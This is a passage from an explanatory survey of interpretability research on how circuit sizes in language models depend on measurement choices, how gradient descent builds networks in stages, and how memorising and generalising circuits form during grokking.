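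The same study's figure of about 200 neurons includes only MLP neurons, not attention heads, and the same neuron at two token positions counts twice. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the edges between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. Published diagrams can show fewer neurons than the method selects. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed their threshold, and they chose 23 of these by hand, for their clear descriptions, to draw as the circuit.

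### Different searches, different circuits

Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP on every task and measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. With heads and blocks as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In some models, EAP-IG also selects mostly MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

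Repeating one method does not always give the same circuit either. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a search that goes through a model's edges and deletes those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words by copying from its first appearance. They ran the search on five models from the Pythia family, with separate runs for rarer and more common words, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits from two runs on the same kind of words overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model.

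The circuits nevertheless worked alike. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits for rarer words were slightly larger in these models. In one of them, they contained 4.9% of all edges, compared with 4.1% for more common words. But Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that rare words need a more complex mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task that involved two mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

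The threshold affects circuit size more than the words do. Moving it one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, without changing the study's conclusions. The choice of search method has a still larger effect. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Makou and colleagues attribute this to EAP-IG ranking edges independently, which can select pieces that do not connect. Counts based on EAP-IG, including Elimadi's, may therefore be well above the true minimum. A comparison between two models could still hold if the method overestimates circuit size by a similar factor in both.

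### Contributions that cancel

A researcher can also count components without ablating anything, by adding up what each one contributes to the logit of the predicted token. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the count depends heavily on how the researcher treats negative contributions. Suppose that one unit adds 6 to the logit and another adds 4, while a hundred units add 0.5 each and a hundred more subtract 0.5 each. The small contributions cancel, so the two large units account for the whole net total of 10. The positive contributions alone add up to 60, and it takes 90 units to reach 90% of that. If the researcher ignores signs, the total is 110, and it takes 180 units to reach 90%.

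Oskin made this comparison on a newly trained model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The units were single neurons and single output channels of attention heads, 46,080 in all. Using the same contributions for the same 115 predictions, the median number of units needed to reach 90% of the total was 53 for the net sum, 11,974 for the sum of the positive contributions, and 23,971 for the sum of their absolute values. According to Oskin, the two larger counts follow commonly used conventions.

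The net count leaves out tens of thousands of units because their contributions nearly cancel, but they might cancel only because all of them are present. Oskin tested this by intervention. Removing units one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, changed the prediction after a median of 13. Oskin also searched for a small set of units that could produce the same token with every other unit at that position set to zero, and the median set had 8 units. Eight random units never produced the token, and the eight largest contributors produced it for only 7% of predictions. So for one kind of model and one kind of prediction, the measured size was 53 units by net count, 13 by removal and 8 by the search for a sufficient set.

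The figure of 8 applies to a single token position, while the rest of the sequence runs as normal. The model only has to give the same top token, which is a looser requirement than recovering 85% of a logit difference. Oskin also left out predictions the model gave a probability below 0.3, and found that more confident predictions depend on fewer units. Different searches can also find different sets of units. When the search started from random units, the set it found overlapped with the original one by 0.31 on average, and a fifth of the pairs had no unit in common.

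### Backups and self-repair

Any method that ablates one component at a time has trouble with a prediction that several sets of units can each produce. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain the problem with a standard example from the study of causation. Two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so removing only Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. If the experimenter also makes sure that Billy's rock misses, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, which shows that her throw was the cause.

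The name mover heads in GPT-2 small behave the same way. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the regular name movers and let all later heads react, the effect was 0.14. Corrupting the backups in the same way had an effect of 0.74, so a ranking based on these scores would put the backups in the circuit first. They then held varying sets of later heads at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate, and averaged the results. This reversed the ranking, because the effect was now 1.16 for the regular name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

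Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage the backups mask. Removing only the three regular name movers does little harm, as Wang and colleagues had found, but removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head on the intact model, so a more precise single ablation would not help to tell them apart.

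Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads this method found to the circuit cut a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method needs a known set of components to remove first, so it can only extend an existing circuit.

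Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups are dormant. They argue that the components that seem to step in are counterweights, which already push against an earlier component's signal in the intact model and push less as that signal weakens. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as a straight line, E = own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the earlier signal (1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with the signal for the opposite answer). A counterweight has a negative γ. With made-up values of 0.5 for "own" and −1.5 for γ, the contribution is −1 in the intact model and 0.5 with the signal removed. An experimenter who compared only those two cases would think the component had switched on.

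Ahmad and colleagues distinguished switches from lines by varying λ in steps while four models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a score of 0.74 for the backups, which also counts against dormancy because a dormant group should score close to zero in an intact model. However, the 81 directions were a selected group, all linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

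The dispute affects which components should be counted as part of the circuit. A researcher who wants to describe normal runs can reasonably leave out a dormant backup, which plays no part in them, but leaving out a counterweight would omit a working part that is active in every run. Ahmad and colleagues add that ablating with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts sets λ to different values, which depend on the data. Two studies can therefore measure different amounts of self-repair in the same component only because they ablated it differently.

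Redundancy also helps explain why repeated searches disagree. Suppose that two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough. ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second still carries the signal, and then has to keep the second. Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in the data can change such choices. An attribution method scores the two edges separately and may give both a low score, in which case the circuit loses the signal. Depending on the search, the same redundant pair can add zero, one or two edges to the circuit's measured size.

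### What a size claim must state

Four of the counts mentioned so far could each follow the words "the circuit has only". The table shows what each one means.

| Count | Unit | Behaviour | Test | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (Wang and colleagues) | Attention heads | Indirect object task, averaged over prompts | 87% of the logit difference | Averages |
| 1,000 (Elimadi, standard model) | Edges between heads and MLP blocks | Indirect object task, averaged over 200 prompts | 85% faithfulness | Prompts with the names swapped |
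| About 200 (Arora and colleagues) | MLP neurons, counted per token position | Subject-verb agreement, averaged over four sentence types | Near-perfect faithfulness | Averages |
| 8 (Oskin) | Neurons and attention channels at one position | A single next-token prediction | Same top token | Zeros |

No two rows are comparable, so the counts can't be used to rank the behaviours by simplicity. Two circuit sizes are comparable only if they share the same entries in the last four columns and come from the same search method, with the same threshold or grid of sizes and the same rule for backups and negative contributions. If the search cannot rule out a smaller circuit, a paper should report the count as an upper bound.

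A claim about circuit size should also give the number of candidate units, because shares and absolute counts can move in opposite directions. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, the average circuit's share of all edges fell from 31% in the smallest Pythia model to 3% in the largest, while its number of edges rose from about 400 to about 2,300. A study of how circuits change with scale could report either measure.

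Where possible, researchers should publish the whole curve of faithfulness against size. Readers can then apply their own faithfulness target and see whether it falls on a steep part of the curve, where the count is fairly stable, or on a plateau like the one in Elimadi's standard model.

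## How gradient descent adds components during training

Training starts from random weights, and in many networks gradient descent then builds the final solution in stages. Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens. They measure simplicity by effective width, the number of hidden units needed to compute the same function as the network. Early in training, one unit would be enough. Later it would take two, then three, until the network fits the data. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with long plateaus between sudden drops.

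The effect of an extra unit depends on the architecture. In an attention model it adds a head, and in a ReLU network it adds a kink, a place where the slope of the output changes. In a linear network, whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, it raises the rank, the number of independent directions along which information can pass from input to output.

### Saddle points

A plateau occurs when the weights pass close to a saddle point. The gradient is zero at a saddle point, so gradient descent would never leave if it started exactly there. However, the loss falls in some directions away from the point and rises in others.

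The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and is trained to return the input unchanged. Its loss is ½(1 − uv)². If both weights are zero, the loss is 0.5. Changing only one of them doesn't change the product or the loss, so the gradient is zero. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, but moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510.

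Progress near this point is slow because each weight grows at a rate roughly equal to the other weight, and both are tiny. The growth is exponential, so the weights take about as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1. The first stage lowers the loss by only 0.01, which looks like a plateau, and nearly all of the improvement comes in the second stage.

### How a wide network can act like a narrow one

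This example has only one saddle point, but larger networks have many, because the best solution of a narrow network reappears in every wider network of the same type as a fixed point, where the gradient is zero.

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best possible fit, although one neuron is too few to fit the data well. Its gradient is zero. If we copy the neuron and split its outgoing weight between the two copies, 30% to one and 70% to the other, the wider network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The gradient of each outgoing weight depends only on those errors and the neuron's activation, so it is still zero. The gradient of each incoming weight is also proportional to the neuron's outgoing weight, so it is 30% or 70% of its original value, which was zero.

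Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero has the same effect as splitting a neuron into two copies, if such a neuron outputs zero. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered both constructions in two-layer networks in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues extended them to convolutional and attention layers. In the wider network, the fixed point is usually a saddle, because changing the two copies in different ways can reduce the loss.

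Training also preserves some relations between units. Two units with equal incoming and outgoing weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Its outgoing weight has no gradient because its activation is zero, and its incoming weights have none because its outgoing weight is zero. In ReLU networks, two neurons with proportional weights also stay proportional. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that training cannot leave. A 1,000-neuron network that starts on the manifold for effective width 1 will behave like a network with one neuron however long it trains.

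Real networks start from random weights, so their units are only approximately equal or zero. Each stage of training begins with the weights near a saddle where the network does as well as it can with effective width h. Small deviations grow during the plateau until one of these approximate equalities no longer holds, which gives the network one more effective unit. The weights then move close to the manifold for width h + 1, the loss drops, and the weights approach the best solution of that width. If this solution does not fit the data, it is the next saddle.

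This works only if the deviations add one unit, or a few, at a time. That requires something in the network to grow much faster than everything else. Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms that can cause this.

### Linear networks: some directions grow faster

A linear network with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons might have to double the first input and copy the second. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, the correlations between inputs and outputs consist of two directions, with strengths (called singular values) of 2 and 1.

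While the weights are small, the network outputs almost nothing, so its error is almost equal to the target. The weights along a direction with singular value s therefore grow in proportion to e^(st). If they start at 0.01, the weights along the first direction reach 1 after ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, units of time. In the same time, the weights along the second direction grow by a factor of e^2.3, or about 10, and reach only 0.1. In general, if ε is the initial scale, the weights along the second direction are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when those along the first reach order 1, which here gives 0.01^(1 − 1/2) = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues started their simulation of a linear network from weights of about one millionth, which would leave the second direction at 0.001 in this example.

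For suitably aligned initial weights, an exact formula covers the whole of training. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, restate it from earlier work by Andrew Saxe and others. Let θ be the strength the network has learned along a direction with singular value λ, and θ₀ its initial value. In the time units used above,

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)·e^(−2λt))

Each direction's strength is the product of its weights in the two layers, so it starts at 0.01², or 0.0001. At t = 2.5, the first direction has reached about half of its final strength and the second only 1.5%. At t = 3.5, the first has reached 98% and the second 10%. The second reaches half of its final strength only at t = 4.6. Between t = 3.5 and t = 4.6, the network roughly doubles the first input and ignores the second, which a single hidden neuron could also do.

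However, all 50 neurons align with the first direction, some strongly and some weakly, so removing any one of them would change the output a little. The effective width is 1, but a researcher who counted neurons by ablation could get a number close to 50.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the theory on real images. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. The loss dropped suddenly twice, and a singular value of the first layer's weights grew each time. The third-largest singular value stayed near zero. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. The singular value that governs the plateau's length in the linear network is 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1.

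### Attention: some units grow faster

The second mechanism applies to linear attention, a simplified form of attention that doesn't normalise the attention weights. A head's output depends on the product of its query, key and value weights. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. While all three sets of weights are small, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. A head that starts with slightly larger weights therefore grows faster, and the difference between it and the other heads widens.

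The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at t = 49, when the second has only reached 1/(100 − 49), or about 0.02. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have been at 0.5 when the first reached 1.

In this case the order of learning comes from the random initial weights, whereas in the linear network it comes from the data. The theory therefore makes different predictions for the two architectures, and simulations by Zhang and colleagues matched them.

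| | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the stages | Different singular values in the data | Different initial weights in the units |
| Effect of making the singular values equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus become shorter but remain |
| Effect of adding units | Almost none | Plateaus become shorter |
| Weights between two stages | Low-rank, with every unit involved | Sparse, with unused units near zero |

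Adding heads shortens the plateaus because, with more random draws, the largest initial values are closer together. The scale of the initial weights also affects linear attention more than it affects a linear network. Making the weights ten times smaller lengthens the first plateau by a fixed amount in a linear network, but makes it about ten times as long in linear attention.

Zhang and colleagues link low-rank weights to differences in the data and sparse weights to differences in initialisation (last row of the table). When the weights are sparse, ablating an unused head changes almost nothing, so the number of heads that matter is close to the effective width. When the weights are low-rank, the number of components that matter can be much larger than the effective width, as in the network with 50 neurons. Training in stages can therefore keep the effective width low without producing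 a circuit with few components.

### Where the theory stops

The results about fixed points and preserved relations cover deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues' analysis of how the weights move covers only two-layer networks, and part of it is heuristic. Researchers have proved the whole sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has a separate path to the output. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks behave like linear ones.

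Simulations of networks with three or four layers also show plateaus and drops. A network with several layers could add its next unit in any of them. If it has connections that skip layers, as a transformer does, it might also begin with most of its layers unused and start using them later. Nobody has worked out which of these happens in a transformer.

Some activation functions, such as tanh, don't follow this pattern. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small initial weights behaves like a linear one at first, and its neurons align. But tanh flattens out for larger inputs, so a single neuron can't replace a group of aligned neurons of different sizes, and training doesn't keep the neurons aligned. The theory no longer predicts the network's behavior after the first drop in the loss.

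Starting from large random weights can also remove the stages. The network is then far from any manifold of low effective width, and its loss typically falls smoothly. At intermediate scales the plateaus are weaker, but the solutions still become more complex in roughly the same order. Large initial weights can still produce stages if they have low rank. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from such weights, which lie far from any saddle but close to a narrow manifold. The loss fell without an initial plateau and then went through the usual stages.

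A small final effective width also does not mean that a small network could have found the solution. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) study a parity task in which only k of D bits count and the learner does not know which. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough. To discover them, the learner needs a gradient that differs detectably between possible sets of bits. Singh and colleagues define effective width differently from Zhang and colleagues, as the number of dimensions needed to approximate the hidden neurons' activations to a given accuracy. In an idealised model of training that starts from non-negative weights, they find that this width times the number of fresh examples must be about D^(k−1), ignoring constants and logarithms.

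For three relevant bits out of 100, the product is 10,000. A network with a tenth of the initial width therefore needs about ten times as many examples before it can make progress. Extra units can help training find a solution even if the solution hardly needs them. The stages that Zhang and colleagues describe concern the function a network computes at each point in training, so they are compatible with this result, but they are not evidence that the unused units were unnecessary.

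### Muon and the loss of stages

The theory assumes gradient descent, in which a direction with a larger gradient gets a larger step. Muon, a newer training algorithm that DeepSeek used for its V4 models, removes most of this difference. It keeps the singular directions of each weight matrix's gradient but makes their singular values approximately equal.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon that equalises the singular values of each update exactly and has no momentum (it does not carry over part of the previous steps). In the example with singular values of 2 and 1, the weights along both directions grow at the same constant speed. The weaker direction is complete when its weights in each layer reach 1, and the stronger when its weights reach √2, about 1.41. If the weights start at 0.01 and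 grow by 1 per unit of time, the weaker direction finishes at t = 0.99 and the stronger at t = 1.40. There is no plateau between them because the weights never come near the saddle. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention, in which all the heads grow at once.

They also looked for cases where this affects what a network learns. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer with two heads per layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. They then tested it on steps of −2, which were not in the training data. After training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches), the model performed almost as well on −2 as on 2, and one head contributed more than the other. The model trained with the Muon optimizer used both heads about equally and did poorly on −2.

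Another experiment used a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items. Each input format appeared in training with only two output formats, leaving 35 of the 49 combinations unseen. SGD found a shared solution of rank 4 that also worked for the unseen combinations. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training data equally well, but its solution had a higher effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry substantial weight) and failed on the unseen combinations.

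Learning in stages can also be a disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and it reached a higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. SGD favours the stronger feature first, which helps only if that feature generalises. All of these tasks are small, and the study does not establish whether Muon has similar effects on large language models.

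Noise in the gradient may restore the stages. Each batch contains only some of the training examples, so its gradient differs randomly from the full gradient. In the simplest case, the idealised update for one direction depends only on the sign of its gradient. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the true gradient is 0.1, the noisy gradient has the right sign slightly more than half the time, so the average step is about 0.08. Doubling the true gradient to 0.2 roughly doubles the average step, to about 0.16. The average step is again nearly proportional to the gradient, so stronger directions grow faster.

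Jacobs and Burkholz prove this for linear networks under a simplified model of the noise. In their experiments with vision and language models, smaller batches led to representations with lower effective rank. But with two layers, their equations produce much weaker delays than ordinary gradient descent does, and the delays grow only as layers are added. Dragutinović and colleagues trained on batches in the experiment with seven formats, and spectral gradient descent still failed. Noise can therefore restore some of the ordering, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution SGD would.

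Unlike the idealised version, practical versions of Muon equalise the singular values only approximately and add a small constant for numerical stability. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that such an update can amount to a gradient descent step plus a disturbance whose total over training is finite, in which case training stays within a bounded distance of gradient descent. This result concerns the solution that training eventually approaches, and the order of learning could still differ. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) finds that Muon tends to spread strength evenly over many directions, which can help when a task needs many of them.

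### Circuits in Pythia during training

Unlike the networks in the theory, language models have many layers and full attention, and developers have usually trained them with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Their overall loss also tends to fall smoothly, but Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work in which a smooth average hid sudden improvements in particular skills. Researchers looking for stages therefore have to follow individual behaviours.

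Tigges and colleagues did this with the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved checkpoints from 300 billion tokens of training. They searched models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights for circuits that perform four tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and completing a range of years with a later year.

The components of these circuits appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens in most models. Name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models began to identify indirect objects. This timing fits the idea that models gain abilities when particular components appear. The results fit less well with the prediction that more heads shorten plateaus, because beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any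 sooner. On the indirect object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned at about the same pace as the one with 160 million. However, the prediction comes from linear attention models in which only the number of heads varies, and the Pythia models differ in many other ways.

After the circuits had formed, some heads stopped performing their functions. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this function towards the end of training, and a head in the last layer took it over at about the same time. Performance on the tasks remained stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this, but they did not test that explanation.

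They tested whether the procedure stayed the same while the heads changed. For each step of the indirect object circuit, they measured how much of the effect came from the expected type of head, as a share of the effect of all the heads that could have influenced that step. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they stayed fairly constant at the checkpoints tested after the circuit formed. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-weight model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. The procedure also differed slightly from the one in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the heads that lower the logits of names already in the prompt help the model, because they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name.

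Zhang and colleagues' theory explains how units appear during training, but it does not describe this kind of turnover. Because of this turnover, a list of a circuit's heads at one checkpoint may be out of date at the next, while a description of the circuit's procedure may still be correct.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of heads and MLP blocks in its circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations are based on a handful of models, and the averages include early checkpoints from before the models could do the tasks.

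Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size sometimes stayed stable during training and sometimes fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern by model or task. It did not follow the path the theory predicts for effective width, which rises in steps and then levels off. But they counted heads and MLP blocks rather than measuring effective width, and small changes in faithfulness near the 80% target can change that count considerably. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory on this point.

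### Bigrams come first

A bigram prediction uses only the current token to predict the next one, such as "York" after "New". Early in training, language models' predictions come to resemble bigram predictions, before the models learn to use more of the context. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the weights responsible. They froze a model's weights and trained a mask to keep as few of them as possible while still reproducing bigram predictions, setting the rest to zero.

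The subnetworks' match to a bigram model stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of the full model's size. In the Pythia model with one billion weights, one subnetwork had 0.17% of the weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. Its prediction errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The largest share of the subnetwork's weights was in the first MLP layer.

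A trained mask can create a behaviour the model does not use. Chang and Bergen even found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, although these matched bigrams less well. Stronger evidence comes from removing the subnetwork from a trained model, which then repeated a single frequent token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. So what the model learns later seems to still depend on its early, simple predictions.

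This order agrees with the theory in that the model learns simple predictions first. But bigrams are simple because they need little context, whereas simplicity in the theory depends on the number of units. Bigrams are not simple by description length, since a complete table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, and even the compressed version in the model takes millions of weights. If language models do learn the simplest things first, effective width may not be the measure of simplicity that predicts the order.

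The subnetwork also became less compact later in training. In the one-billion-weight model, it was most compact at about step 4,000 of 143,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled bigrams. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at about step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. By then, its weights had also spread to more layers, with 18% in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused the original weights for subtler predictions. A circuit's size at the end of training may therefore overstate how many weights the model needed when it first learned the behaviour.

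### A circuit that forms without better predictions

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows a circuit in the smallest Pythia model that completes common German trigrams (sequences of three tokens). One neuron in the circuit is active on German text. Neurons in later layers respond to particular trigrams and raise the logit of the last token, but in the trained model they do this only if the German neuron is active.

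The two parts formed early and separately. Around checkpoint 10, the model learned to predict almost all of the trigrams, and the German neuron began to distinguish German from English. Ablating the neuron then hardly affected the trigram predictions. Over the rest of training, those predictions came to depend on the neuron, until ablating it more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit because it combines parts that already existed.

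Unlike a step in the staircase picture, the connection formed gradually, without a plateau or a sudden drop, and brought almost no improvement on the trigrams. The loss on them had fallen early and barely changed afterwards.

The German neuron was one of 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English well at some point in training. Most could do so only briefly, around checkpoint 10, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. In the theory, one or a few effective units grow at a time, and each addition lowers the loss. Many neurons can share one effective unit, as in the linear network, so having 229 such neurons does not by itself contradict the theory. But the theory does not explain why the model would lose most of these detectors.

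The early jump in ability affected English and German text at once, and it coincided with a warm-up period in which the developers gradually increased the step size. Quirke and colleagues think this schedule may explain part of the jump, which would make the jump weaker evidence that the model escaped from a saddle. They also selected trigrams for which the German neuron mattered, so other trigrams may not depend on it.

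Gradient descent normally makes a change because the change reduces the loss somewhere, and Quirke and colleagues suggest where this circuit might do so. If the model stores many trigrams in superposition, unrelated text can partly activate the neurons that recognise them. Requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent this on text in other languages. The circuit would then improve predictions on text that the trigram test left out, and its slow growth would be consistent with gradient descent. The circuit might also grow because of something other than the prediction loss, such as weight decay. Zhang and colleagues leave weight decay out of their theory, and Varma and colleagues use it to explain grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising.

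## Memorising circuits and generalising circuits

A network can get its training examples right in two ways. A memorising circuit stores the answers, so it is correct only on those examples, while a generalising circuit computes them by a rule that also holds on unseen examples. Some networks learn the memorising circuit first and the generalising one later. In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples, but its accuracy on unseen examples stays low until much later in training, when it rises sharply. Alethea Power and others first reported grokking in small transformers that learned arithmetic and similar tasks.

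The plateau before a grokking network's test performance rises differs from the plateaus in Zhang and colleagues' theory, where the network fits the training data badly until it adds a unit. The grokking network already fits the training data almost perfectly, so its training errors cannot explain why it keeps changing.

### A circuit for modular addition

The best-understood example is addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 50 is 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

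Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the final network adds two numbers, a and b:

1. The token vectors turn each number into the cosine and sine of an angle. For the number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the number 100 sits 100/113 of the way round a circle.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). A full turn brings an angle back to its starting point, which takes care of the "modulo" part.
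3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine these two values into cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) to get the logit of c.

One frequency alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 moves the angle by 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Some of the other frequencies give that answer a low score. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is only 1.4, while the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

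Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. The circuit is therefore small in terms of frequencies, using 5 of a possible 56, but not in terms of neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

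Knowing the frequencies also allowed Nanda and colleagues to follow the circuit as it formed. At each point in training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, which falls as the generalising circuit improves. They also measured the training loss with the five frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to rely on that circuit for the training pairs. These measures divide training into three phases:

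- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network gradually switches to the generalising circuit on the training pairs. The sum of its squared weights falls, but the test loss stays high.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss finally drops.

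The generalising circuit therefore exists well before the test accuracy rises. The memorising circuit apparently keeps adding wrong answers on unseen pairs until the cleanup.

### A sparse subnetwork for parity

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla found a generalising circuit with far fewer neurons. Their task was sparse parity, in which the network had to discover which three of the 40 bits count. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on 1,000 random examples, using weight decay, and repeated this with five random seeds. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still near chance, and test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

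Merrill and colleagues isolated the neurons responsible by ranking the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removing them, starting with the smallest. They defined the active subnetwork as the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that still gave the full network's prediction on every input. This criterion is stricter than recovering 80% or 85% of an average score, although only the predicted label has to match. The active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell, and the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

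They then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump in test accuracy, these neurons had about the same average weight norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the norm of the other neurons slowly decayed. Around the jump, the few growing neurons began to reproduce the full network's predictions by themselves. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first and later died out.

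The counts suggest how the subnetworks work. Merrill and colleagues built networks for three-bit parity by hand, and the two that list patterns of bits have eight and six neurons. They therefore suspect that the trained network learns something like this list. If so, the generalising circuit is a small lookup table, which works on unseen inputs because it ignores the other 37 bits. Training did not find the smaller networks that compute parity by counting.

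"Memorising" only roughly describes the dense network that comes first. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular arithmetic. Before grokking addition, the networks got some unseen pairs right, and the share they got right matched the share of unseen pairs that appeared in the training set in the opposite order. They had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. With division, where order matters, test accuracy stayed near zero until grokking.

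### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain grokking through weight decay, which both of these studies used. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger logits. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network therefore does best with an efficient circuit, one that produces large logits from small weights.

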